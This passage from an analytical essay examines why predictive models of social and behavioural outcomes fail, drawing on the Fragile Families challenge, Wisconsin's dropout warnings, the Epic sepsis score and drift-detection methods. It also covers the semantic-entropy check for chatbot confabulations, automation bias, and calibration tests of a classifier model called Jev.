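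The organizers released six of the age-15 outcomes for half the families and asked other researchers to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

None of the 160 teams that entered predicted any outcome well. The best R², where 0 is no better than guessing the average, was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%. The winning entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Three of these described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the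 outcome or something close to it.

A model with a low R² can still be useful and well calibrated. Suppose 5% of families are evicted, and a model correctly gives one family in ten a risk of 20% and the rest a risk of 3.3%. Its R² is only about 0.05, yet it identifies a group with six times the risk of the others. Four out of five families in that group will keep their homes, as a score of 20% implies.

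The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams' models also tended to do badly on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes. Agreement among models therefore offers only limited reassurance, because competent models will all converge on the average for similar families in the data, whatever happens to a particular family.

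Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to check whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The selected model improved the median R² by only 0.01 over a regression on a single variable. Height at 15 was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at nine did equally well.

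These results come from half the families in one study and from predictions six years ahead. Government agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. But Cantrell and colleagues tested their models on children of the same age as those in the training data, whereas a deployed model has to predict for later groups, whose circumstances may have changed.

### Where the error comes from

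Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, split the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people whose recorded data are identical. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. The first corresponds to irreducible uncertainty and the second to uncertainty from ignorance.

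To find out what lay behind the errors, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many children whose grades had surprised the Challenge's best model. Grades ran from 1 to 4, and the names are pseudonyms:

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games |
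| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor and several relatives looked after her |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was much worse than "not very close", the lowest answer available |

No survey at age nine could have recorded Charles's move to the basement. The survey could have asked about Lola's neighbor but didn't, and it asked about Hennessey's mother too crudely. Given the data the teams had, all three cases count as irreducible error.

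People looking back can find a reason for almost any result. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by using interviewers who didn't know the children's grades. But the interviews can't show how many children with similar troubles did as well as predicted, or how much of the total error was irreducible.

Learning error could also have been large, because the teams had 12,942 variables and only 2,121 families to learn from. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have 500,500 parameters. Data on more families would reduce learning error. Asking each family more questions would lower the irreducible error, but could increase learning error.

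*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which describes a similar challenge to predict births, lists small samples among the proposed explanations for the poor results. Larger samples may not help much, however. According to Cantrell and colleagues, *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large government registers, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

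### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department scored middle-school students on their chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about each student, such as test scores, family income and race, and also labeled each student as at low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened later:

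| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The system ranked students fairly well (AUC 0.80). Perdomo and colleagues contrast this with the Challenge's poor results, but much of the contrast seems to come from the choice of measure. Using the graduation rate for each label as the prediction for every student with that label would give an R² of roughly 0.12, within the range of the Challenge's best entries. A model can be useful for sorting a large population and still predict individual outcomes poorly. A teacher who read "high risk" as "will drop out" would be wrong about more than two-thirds of the students with that label.

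The scores were much too pessimistic. Around 80% of White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time. The system also calculated a margin of error for each score, which was close to 0.03 for the vast majority of students. A White student with a score of 0.35 would therefore have had a range of 0.32 to 0.38, far below the true figure of about 0.8. This resembles confabulation more closely than an ordinary bad score does, because the narrow margin of error falsely indicated that the score was reliable.

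Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign because schools mainly need to know which students to help first, and students with higher scores did graduate at higher rates. They acknowledge that this defense is weaker across groups. Non-White students with an 80% graduation rate had scores of about 0.6, so a school working down the list would have reached White students with the same risk first.

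Such errors were hard to correct quickly. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the department had to wait for each group to finish high school.

Accurate predictions wouldn't show that the system helped anyone. A prediction that a student will drop out looks wrong if the warning leads the school to help and the student graduates, but it looks right if the school does nothing and the student drops out.

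Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were nearly identical, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label. The researchers estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all. Even a 12-point increase would be far too small to explain the 45-point gap between White students' scores and their graduation rate.

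Even if the system's warnings were accurate, they could have been useless to schools that didn't know how to act on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried a model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students it rated lowest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the lowest-rated 11% in a model that also used facts about individuals. They argue that help would do about as much good in either group. This is plausible, but it assumes that the same help works equally well for both, which the data can't confirm. The simpler model would also miss struggling students in good schools. However, it makes no prediction about a particular child,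 and The Markup (2023) quotes Perdomo calling it a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation rates.

### The case against predicting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to making decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including Upstart's lending system and COMPAS, which American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They argue that seven flaws recur in such systems and that better engineering can't easily fix them.

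One of these flaws is that the model predicts a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. COMPAS predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years or fail to appear in court, but an arrest isn't the same as a crime. Another flaw is that the decision can change the outcome. For example, a higher bail amount can make a person more likely to reoffend.

A third flaw is dataset shift. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pretrial decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data. A score that meant a 10% risk in the original data would mean about 1% in those places, if the tool ranked people equally well. Courts that follow the standard thresholds then detain too many people, and they can't learn from the mistake because they never see what those people would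 have done if released.

Wang and colleagues also argue that social outcomes can't be predicted accurately, with or without machine learning. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. In the version published in 2024, they word the thesis slightly differently, writing that these systems "fail on [their] own terms".

Without a model, someone still has to decide whom to release, and judges make predictions too. Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could reduce detention by 40% without increasing crime, and also reduce racial disparities. This is a projection, and it doesn't answer the objection that arrests are a poor measure of crime. But it does show that we can't condemn a model for its errors without comparing it with the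 people it would replace.

In the Wisconsin study, the system ranked students fairly well, so a general claim that social outcomes can't be predicted is too strong. But the study also supports another of Wang and colleagues' points, that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

Putting the burden of proof on developers seems reasonable, and *AI cannot predict the future*, a post about the critique, lists 27 questions for this purpose. It is harder to accept that every such system should be rejected by default. A weak but calibrated score would be a bad reason to keep someone in jail, but it does little harm if it leads a school to offer tutoring to some students who would have graduated anyway.

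### Behavioral foundation models

COMPAS and the Wisconsin system each make one kind of prediction. Behavioral foundation models are instead trained on records of many kinds of behavior, and their developers hope to apply them to new questions about people. Several are language models with extra training, so their predictions about a person can take the same form as their other answers.

Centaur, described in a 2025 *Nature* article, is a language model trained on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 experiments. Yobi, a company that sells predictions of consumer behavior, lists the article among its team's publications on its web page *The first Behavioral Foundation Model* and says that Centaur predicts behavior "in entirely new settings". The tests covered psychological tasks such as decision-making and memory. Success on a new experiment is evidence that Centaur generalizes,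 but weak evidence that it can predict whether a participant will finish school or commit a crime.

Be.FM (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Meta's language model Llama trained on economic games, personality tests and economics articles. In a test of reproducing the spread of choices people make in games about sharing, trust and risk, it usually came much closer than general language models did. But the human results came from the same online platform as Be.FM's training data, so the test doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar game.

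Xie and colleagues did hold out people in another test. Be.FM predicted the personality scores of 1,963 people whose data it wasn't trained on, using only facts such as age, race and gender. The larger version's predictions had a realistic spread, much closer to the real one than that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The larger version's average error was 7.3 points on a scale from 10 to 50, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 7.1.

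*Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) describes the Large Behavioral Model, a language model trained further to predict how a particular person will act in a dilemma, such as whether they will report pressure to break a rule. Its input is a description of the situation and a psychological profile of up to 74 traits. Yellin and colleagues trained it on three-quarters of their 55 scenarios and tested it on the rest. Most questions had five options. The model chose the right one 48% of the time with five traits and 62% with 20, and adding more traits barely improved its accuracy. Without the extra training, the same language model scored about 42%, mostly because some answers are more common than others.

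The paper doesn't mention holding out any participants from training. If the same people appear in training and testing, the model could have learned how a person with a certain profile tends to answer, and 20 traits may be enough to make a profile nearly unique. This could explain part of the gain from longer profiles, a gain that the models without the extra training didn't show.

The descriptions may also give away some of the answers. In one sample prompt, the model has to predict whether a man disclosed a mistake at work, but its input includes what he wrote after the decision when asked what information he chose to conceal. Other scenarios are hypothetical, so the right answer is what people said they would do. None of the tests involved predicting a real decision before it happened.

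The model outputs an option number and can add written reasons for the person's choice. It gives no probability, and Yellin and colleagues report no test of whether the reasons are right. A reader could therefore get a plausible explanation of why a named person would lie to a manager, with no sign that the model gets almost four in ten answers wrong.

Yobi's model predicts purchases and other consumer actions, mainly to choose which ads people see. Frank Portman, the company's technical chief, says in Stack Overflow's undated interview *Why intent prediction needs more than an LLM* that the model is "transductive on the behavior side". This means it has a learned representation of each behavior in its training data but can't form one for a new behavior, so Yobi adds new behaviors through a separate process. Portman considers this a minor limitation, because the range of things people might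 do changes slowly, while individuals change what they do all the time. The company has put more effort into handling new people.

Portman also says that a campaign can do well for a product "nowhere near" the training data, and Yobi repeats the claim on its website without giving results. The two statements could both be true, because Yobi adjusts its model for each campaign and feeds in purchases as they happen. But a campaign that succeeds after those adjustments doesn't show that the first predictions were accurate. To test that, Yobi would have to leave some products out of the training data, predict who will buy them, and publish the results.

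### Honest uncertainty and invented detail

A calibrated model that knows little about people will predict nearly the same thing for all of them. If each prediction equals the average outcome for the people who receive it, then

standard deviation of predictions = √R² × standard deviation of outcomes

The median R² in Cantrell and colleagues' study was 0.03. At that level, the standard deviation of a model's predictions should be only 17% of the standard deviation of the outcomes. Such a model puts almost everyone near the average, which looks unimpressive but accurately reflects how little the data reveal.

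Be.FM's personality scores, by contrast, vary about as much as real people's scores, but their correlation with those scores is only about 0.13. Calibrated predictions with that correlation would vary about 13% as much as real scores, so most of the differences between Be.FM's profiles don't reflect real differences between people. The extra variation also makes the predictions less accurate. Predictions with this spread and correlation have a typical error of about 1.32 standard deviations, compared with 1 for predicting the average for everyone.

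The realistic spread is useful for simulating a crowd. A researcher who wants 1,000 artificial survey respondents needs some anxious ones and some calm ones, and it doesn't matter that none of them matches a real person. But a profile is misleading when someone reads it as a description of a particular applicant or customer. An anxiety score of 41 is then much like a confabulated birthday, because it is specific and plausible but the model had almost no information about the person.

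Narrow models can also produce unfounded detail, as language models do when they confabulate. The Wisconsin system's lowest scores exaggerated how much some students differed from their classmates. A low R² can't show whether a model has this fault, because a model that makes suitably cautious predictions can also have a low R² if the people are hard to predict. Detecting the fault requires comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

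## Who notices the errors: monitoring and users

When outcomes arrive late, a company has to look for other signs that its model is failing. Most monitoring software checks for changes in the inputs or outputs. The people who use the model may also notice that something is wrong.

### Tests for a shift in the inputs

The standard tool is a two-sample test, which compares cases from the training data with recent ones and calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. For a single feature such as income, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the same statistic that FICO cites for its ranking:

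Z = largest value of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)| over all z

F_p(z) is the share of training cases with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share among recent cases. Suppose 40% of a lender's past applicants earned at most $40,000, compared with 52% of recent ones, and the gap is no larger at any other income. Z, the largest gap, is then 0.12. With 100 applicants in each sample, chance alone produces a largest gap of more than 0.19 about one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.12 would not trigger an alarm. With 1,000 in each sample, the 0.19 threshold falls to 0.06, and the same gap would trigger one.

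A lender that tests 20 features at once will get false alarms more often. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per feature.

Rabanser and colleagues compared many versions of this approach on small images that they had altered in various ways. The best version ignored the pixels and tested the classifier's output probabilities, which any company with a classifier already has. The table shows how often it detected a shift:

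| Recent images in the sample | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognize objects photographed from one side and then received photographs from the other. The test detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The test also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right. With a million applicants in each sample, the lender's test would detect a gap of 0.2 percentage points, which is unlikely to matter.

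To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish new cases from old ones. They checked the original classifier's accuracy on the new cases that the second model identified most confidently. This worked in their experiments and needed few labels. A radiologist could label X-rays the same day, but a lender has to wait to learn whether a new loan will be repaid.

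These tests also miss any harmful change that leaves the inputs and scores as they were, like the one in the lender's bad year.

### Disagreement as a warning

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M that is meant to react only to harmful shifts. It relies on the observation that slightly different versions of a model tend to disagree more on cases the model handles badly.

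D3M replaces the last layer of a neural network with a range of plausible last layers. Before launch, it makes many sets of predictions for each of many batches of familiar cases, and records how often the most deviant set differs from the model's normal answers. In use, it repeats this for each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of the familiar batches. For example, if the most deviant set differs on at most 8 of 50 patients in 90% of familiar batches, a new batch with 13 differences would trigger an alarm.

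The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. These are the detection rates for batches of 50 cases:

| Data | Test on the model's outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| Photos, newly collected set | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 87% | 96% | 99% |

The first method is the kind that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. On the new photos, its detection rate was barely above the 10% false-alarm rate set for all the methods. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the original training data and further training while in use, which is a problem if those data are medical records. D3M needs neither, but its results were erratic. On the heart disease data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

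D3M did well at ignoring harmless changes. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance barely declined in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages, its performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

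A hospital that checked one batch a week at the 10% setting would still get about five false alarms a year. Like the tests for input shifts, D3M would miss the change if an illness became deadlier in the same kinds of patients.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

An alarm doesn't measure how much accuracy a model has lost. A company can estimate the loss by reweighting old cases with known outcomes until they resemble the new ones. Suppose a music service's model predicts which subscribers will cancel, and it was right for 90% of active subscribers and 70% of inactive ones. If inactive subscribers rise from 20% to 50% of the total, the model's estimated accuracy falls from 86% to 80%.

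This estimate assumes that the new inactive users behave like the old ones. But the company's software might fail to match users with their listening records and fill in zeros instead. The inputs would then show the same drop in activity, although the users were still listening and no more likely to cancel.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) handles software faults and changes in users separately. Its method uses records of how the software produced each feature to find faults, then recreates those faults in old data with known outcomes. It then reweights the old cases to match the current users, using only features that the faults didn't affect. Running the model on the adjusted data gives an estimate of its current accuracy.

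The researchers tested this on real data with simulated faults. When values were missing from loan records, assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave an average error of 6.7 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced the error to 1.8 points, and the full method reduced it to 1.5. For predictions of cancelled music subscriptions, the corresponding errors were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0 points. These tests favored the method because the researchers gave it information about which faults were present.

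They also followed the music service's model for twelve weeks. Each outcome took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the software failed to attach profile data for many users. The estimates correctly showed that repairing this would help very little, though it would have looked alarming on a dashboard. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect it. Nearly twice as many users had cancelled as in the week before, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Someone relying on outcomes would have learned of the drop more than five weeks later.

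### One input at a time

All these methods work on batches. Detecting a single unfamiliar input is much harder. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found this with aerial photographs in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. A classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% when the images came from a different collection. Tests on batches generally became more reliable as the batches grew from 16 to 64 images. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the six methods that worked on single images had to flag 83% to 88% of the familiar ones too. If 20 out of 1,000 images were unfamiliar, a person would have to look through more than 800 false alarms to find 19 of them.

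### The Epic sepsis score

Epic Systems makes the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a score for the risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software updates it several times an hour for every patient. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

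In June 2021, about three years after the release, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes their statement that nobody had published an independent validation before. They checked the score against 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

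| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The score missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Among patients without alerts, 5.4% had sepsis, slightly below the overall rate of 6.6%. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the score flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors were already treating most of the others.

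Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, that each hospital needs to tune the score, and that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more sepsis, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

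Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis could therefore raise the score by starting antibiotics, and the model would then seem to have predicted the diagnosis.

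Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

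The score ranked patients slightly worse than chance before staff suspected sepsis, when a warning would have been most useful. The impressive figure in the first row came from the same model at the same hospital.

Nurses at Michigan had noticed a different problem much sooner. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed the increase. Three weeks into the pandemic, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals had risen by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, so sicker patients may have justified some of the extra alerts. The nurses noticed the sudden rise because they remembered the month before, but the score's accuracy had been poor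 all along, so there was no change for them to notice.

Epic began rebuilding the model in February 2021, before the Michigan results were published, and released the new version in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now adjust the model using data from their own past patients.

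*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The same score still means different things in different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of patients with alerts did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

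Even this test could miss cases of sepsis, because it counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If staff didn't suspect sepsis in a patient who had it, and the model gave that patient a low score, the test counted the score as correct.

The sepsis score's original failure lasted for years, although the outcomes were available within days or weeks. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that go unnoticed because nobody has set up the right measurement. The sepsis score's failure was the second kind, since Michigan found it using records it already had. A lender's mistakes about the applicants it rejects are closer to the first. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that no central reporting is required when faulty AI affects a patient's care, so other hospitals may not learn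 what one has discovered.

### False citations and repeated answers

In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj uses this as an example of a silent failure, because the false citations looked just like real ones to the lawyer. But the other side's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. They needed only a database of court decisions, not training data, past answers or access to the model.

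Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual reviews. Most of the 36 incidents involved language models. The 53% can't be an estimate of how many AI failures are silent, because the collection contains only incidents that somebody discovered and made public.

Software can catch some confabulations without looking anything up. Farquhar and colleagues' method, from 2024, asks a language model the same question several times and uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning. It then calculates the "semantic entropy":

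entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in a group. Suppose that out of ten answers about a birthday, five give 3 July, three give 15 June and two give 1 January. The entropy is 1.03. It would be zero if all ten gave the same date, even if some wrote "3 July" and others "July 3rd".

Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A version that treated different wordings as different answers averaged 0.69. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now several generations old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

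Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception. It can also raise false alarms, since ten answers to "Name a French city" could all be right and still have high entropy.

D3M and semantic entropy both treat disagreement between outputs as a sign of uncertainty. A language model that samples its words gives varying answers without any changes to the model, whereas D3M has to create disagreement by varying the last layer. Semantic entropy can also flag a single answer, so a chatbot could warn its user immediately. D3M's alarm signals a problem with the predictions for a batch of patients but doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

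### How people respond to wrong answers

People often follow a wrong label even when they have the evidence to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

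People can also disregard wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They also had the caller's report and the family's records, so they could judge the risk for themselves. A loan officer who sees only the score has no other information to check it against.

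Showing people a model's confidence can help them judge when to rely on it without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Those who saw the model's confidence relied on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see it. Doubting the model helps only if a person has a better answer, and cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

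The wording of a chatbot's answer affects how much people trust it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They could also look at other sources, so they could check answers they doubted.

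*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, offers the closest comparison of numbers with prose. People read a language model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They generally overestimated it, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match those probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

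This suggests that a calibrated number is a better warning than fluent prose. But none of these experiments presented the same errors as both scores and text, so they can't establish which form makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Single errors and error rates

A single factual error is usually easier to catch from a chatbot than a single error from a predictive model, because the right answer often already exists, as it did for the birthdays. A single wrong probability is almost impossible to catch. Suppose a lender thinks a group's true risk of default is equally likely to be 5% or 10%. If one borrower defaults, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of 10%. If the borrower repays, the odds shift only to about 1.06 to 1 in favor of 5%. Labels fall somewhere in between, since a second radiologist can check a diagnosis, but nobody can check "will default" on the day of the application.

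A narrow model's errors are easier to catch in aggregate than a chatbot's. Its outputs all have the same form, and many of the outcomes end up in the company's own records. A short program can compare 100,000 scores with those outcomes, both overall and for each branch, age group or month. A chatbot's answers cover many subjects, and no record shows which were right. To estimate its error rate, a company has to pay people to check a sample or use another model that also makes mistakes.

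The narrow model's advantage depends on somebody comparing its predictions with outcomes. A user who doubts a language model's citation can check it without anyone's permission, but neither a patient with a low sepsis score nor their nurse can check thousands of other patients' records. They depend on the hospital or the vendor to do it.

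## Direct tests of the claim, and what a sufficient test needs

Anyone with labelled examples can check Jev's answers against the labels, and several outsiders did so within weeks of its release. On 30 September 2026, Islam, a data engineer at Verne, had Jev sort 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset with 77 categories of banking request. The run cost about nine cents.

Jev chose the dataset's category for 79.5% of the messages, but its average stated probability was 88.1%. It gave a probability of 1.0 for 41% of its answers, and 97.5% of those were right. Only 44% of its answers with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 were right, whereas a calibrated model would get about 65% of such answers right.

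An accuracy of 97.5% means 25 errors per 1,000 answers with a reported probability of 1.0. Verne's test contained about 505 such answers, so the estimate is based on roughly 13 errors, and the true error rate could plausibly be between 14 and 44 per 1,000. Jev reports probabilities to two decimals, so 1.0 may mean anything above 0.995, but a calibrated model would still get at most 5 in 1,000 wrong. If a bank received 100,000 messages like these a month, Jev would misroute about 1,000 of them with a reported probability of 1.0.

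Some of these errors may come from the labels. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, note that Banking77's categories are fine-grained and partly overlap, so a message may have two defensible labels. They ran Jev on 3,076 Banking77 messages and got almost the same results as Verne, with 79.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.087 against Verne's 0.086. The close match makes a fluke unlikely, but neither test shows how Jev would do on a particular bank's messages.

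Islam also tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling. Fitting it on 50 labelled messages cut the median calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels brought it only to 0.058, so adjusting a single constant could not remove most of the remaining error. Jev had given the right category a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of the messages. Rescaling can't correct those zeros, and using Jev's second choice wouldn't recover the right category either.

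### TypeSafe's own evidence

AI Engineer describes TypeSafe's training aim as making answers with a probability of 80% right about 80% of the time. In the launch post, Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is much weaker. A model that was right 60% of the time when it stated 99%, and 40% of the time when it stated 70%, would meet that definition. At least for these messages, Verne's results support the weaker claim and contradict the stronger one.

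TypeSafe has published no calibration figures, but it has published accuracy figures for four business workflows, as Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports. TypeSafe's Jev model scored 67.8%, the same as Anthropic's Sonnet 5, at less than 1% of the cost. But the reference answers were the average of two other models' answers, and TypeSafe's staff wrote the workflows, as the company discloses. If the reference models share a misconception, a model that repeats it is marked correct, so this kind of test is poorly suited to finding confabulations.

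According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe also acknowledges in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Jev scored lowest on the invoice workflow, at 61.8%. If a developer asks Jev whether an invoice is overdue, which requires comparing two dates, Jev will still return a probability in the correct format.

One trial tested Jev against hiring managers' real decisions. The recruitment company Jack & Jill scores 6,000 candidates per job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. In an offline comparison over 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, against 93.9% for a Google language model, a difference that could be due to chance. This is decent evidence that Jev can replace the Google model. But Jev would still have dropped about one in twenty of the candidates the managers wanted, and in normal use nobody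 would have found out.

### Other tasks, other errors

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, using 346,009 requests. On the 22 datasets where Jev had to choose from a list, the median calibration error was 0.028, which is good. It ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for naming the emotion in a short text. The emotion labels came from hashtags, so noisy labels probably explain part of the error on that task. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, most of all where its accuracy was low. If this link between low accuracy and overconfidence is real, Jev's probabilities are least reliable on the tasks where users most need a warning.

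When Deußer and colleagues asked one yes/no question per text, Jev's probabilities of "yes" were slightly too low on average. When they asked about many labels at once, such as 28 possible emotions, the probabilities were too high, averaging 21% although only 4% of the labels applied.

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* found a similar excess in police crash reports, where Jev's probabilities averaged 4.8% and the true rate was 2.7%. A correction fitted to human labels cut the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007. Some of the excess came from the output format. In 2.4 million answers to yes/no questions, Jev never returned a probability below 0.01. If one report in 1,000 mentions a pregnancy, Jev's average probability for that question will be at least ten times too high, however well it reads the reports.

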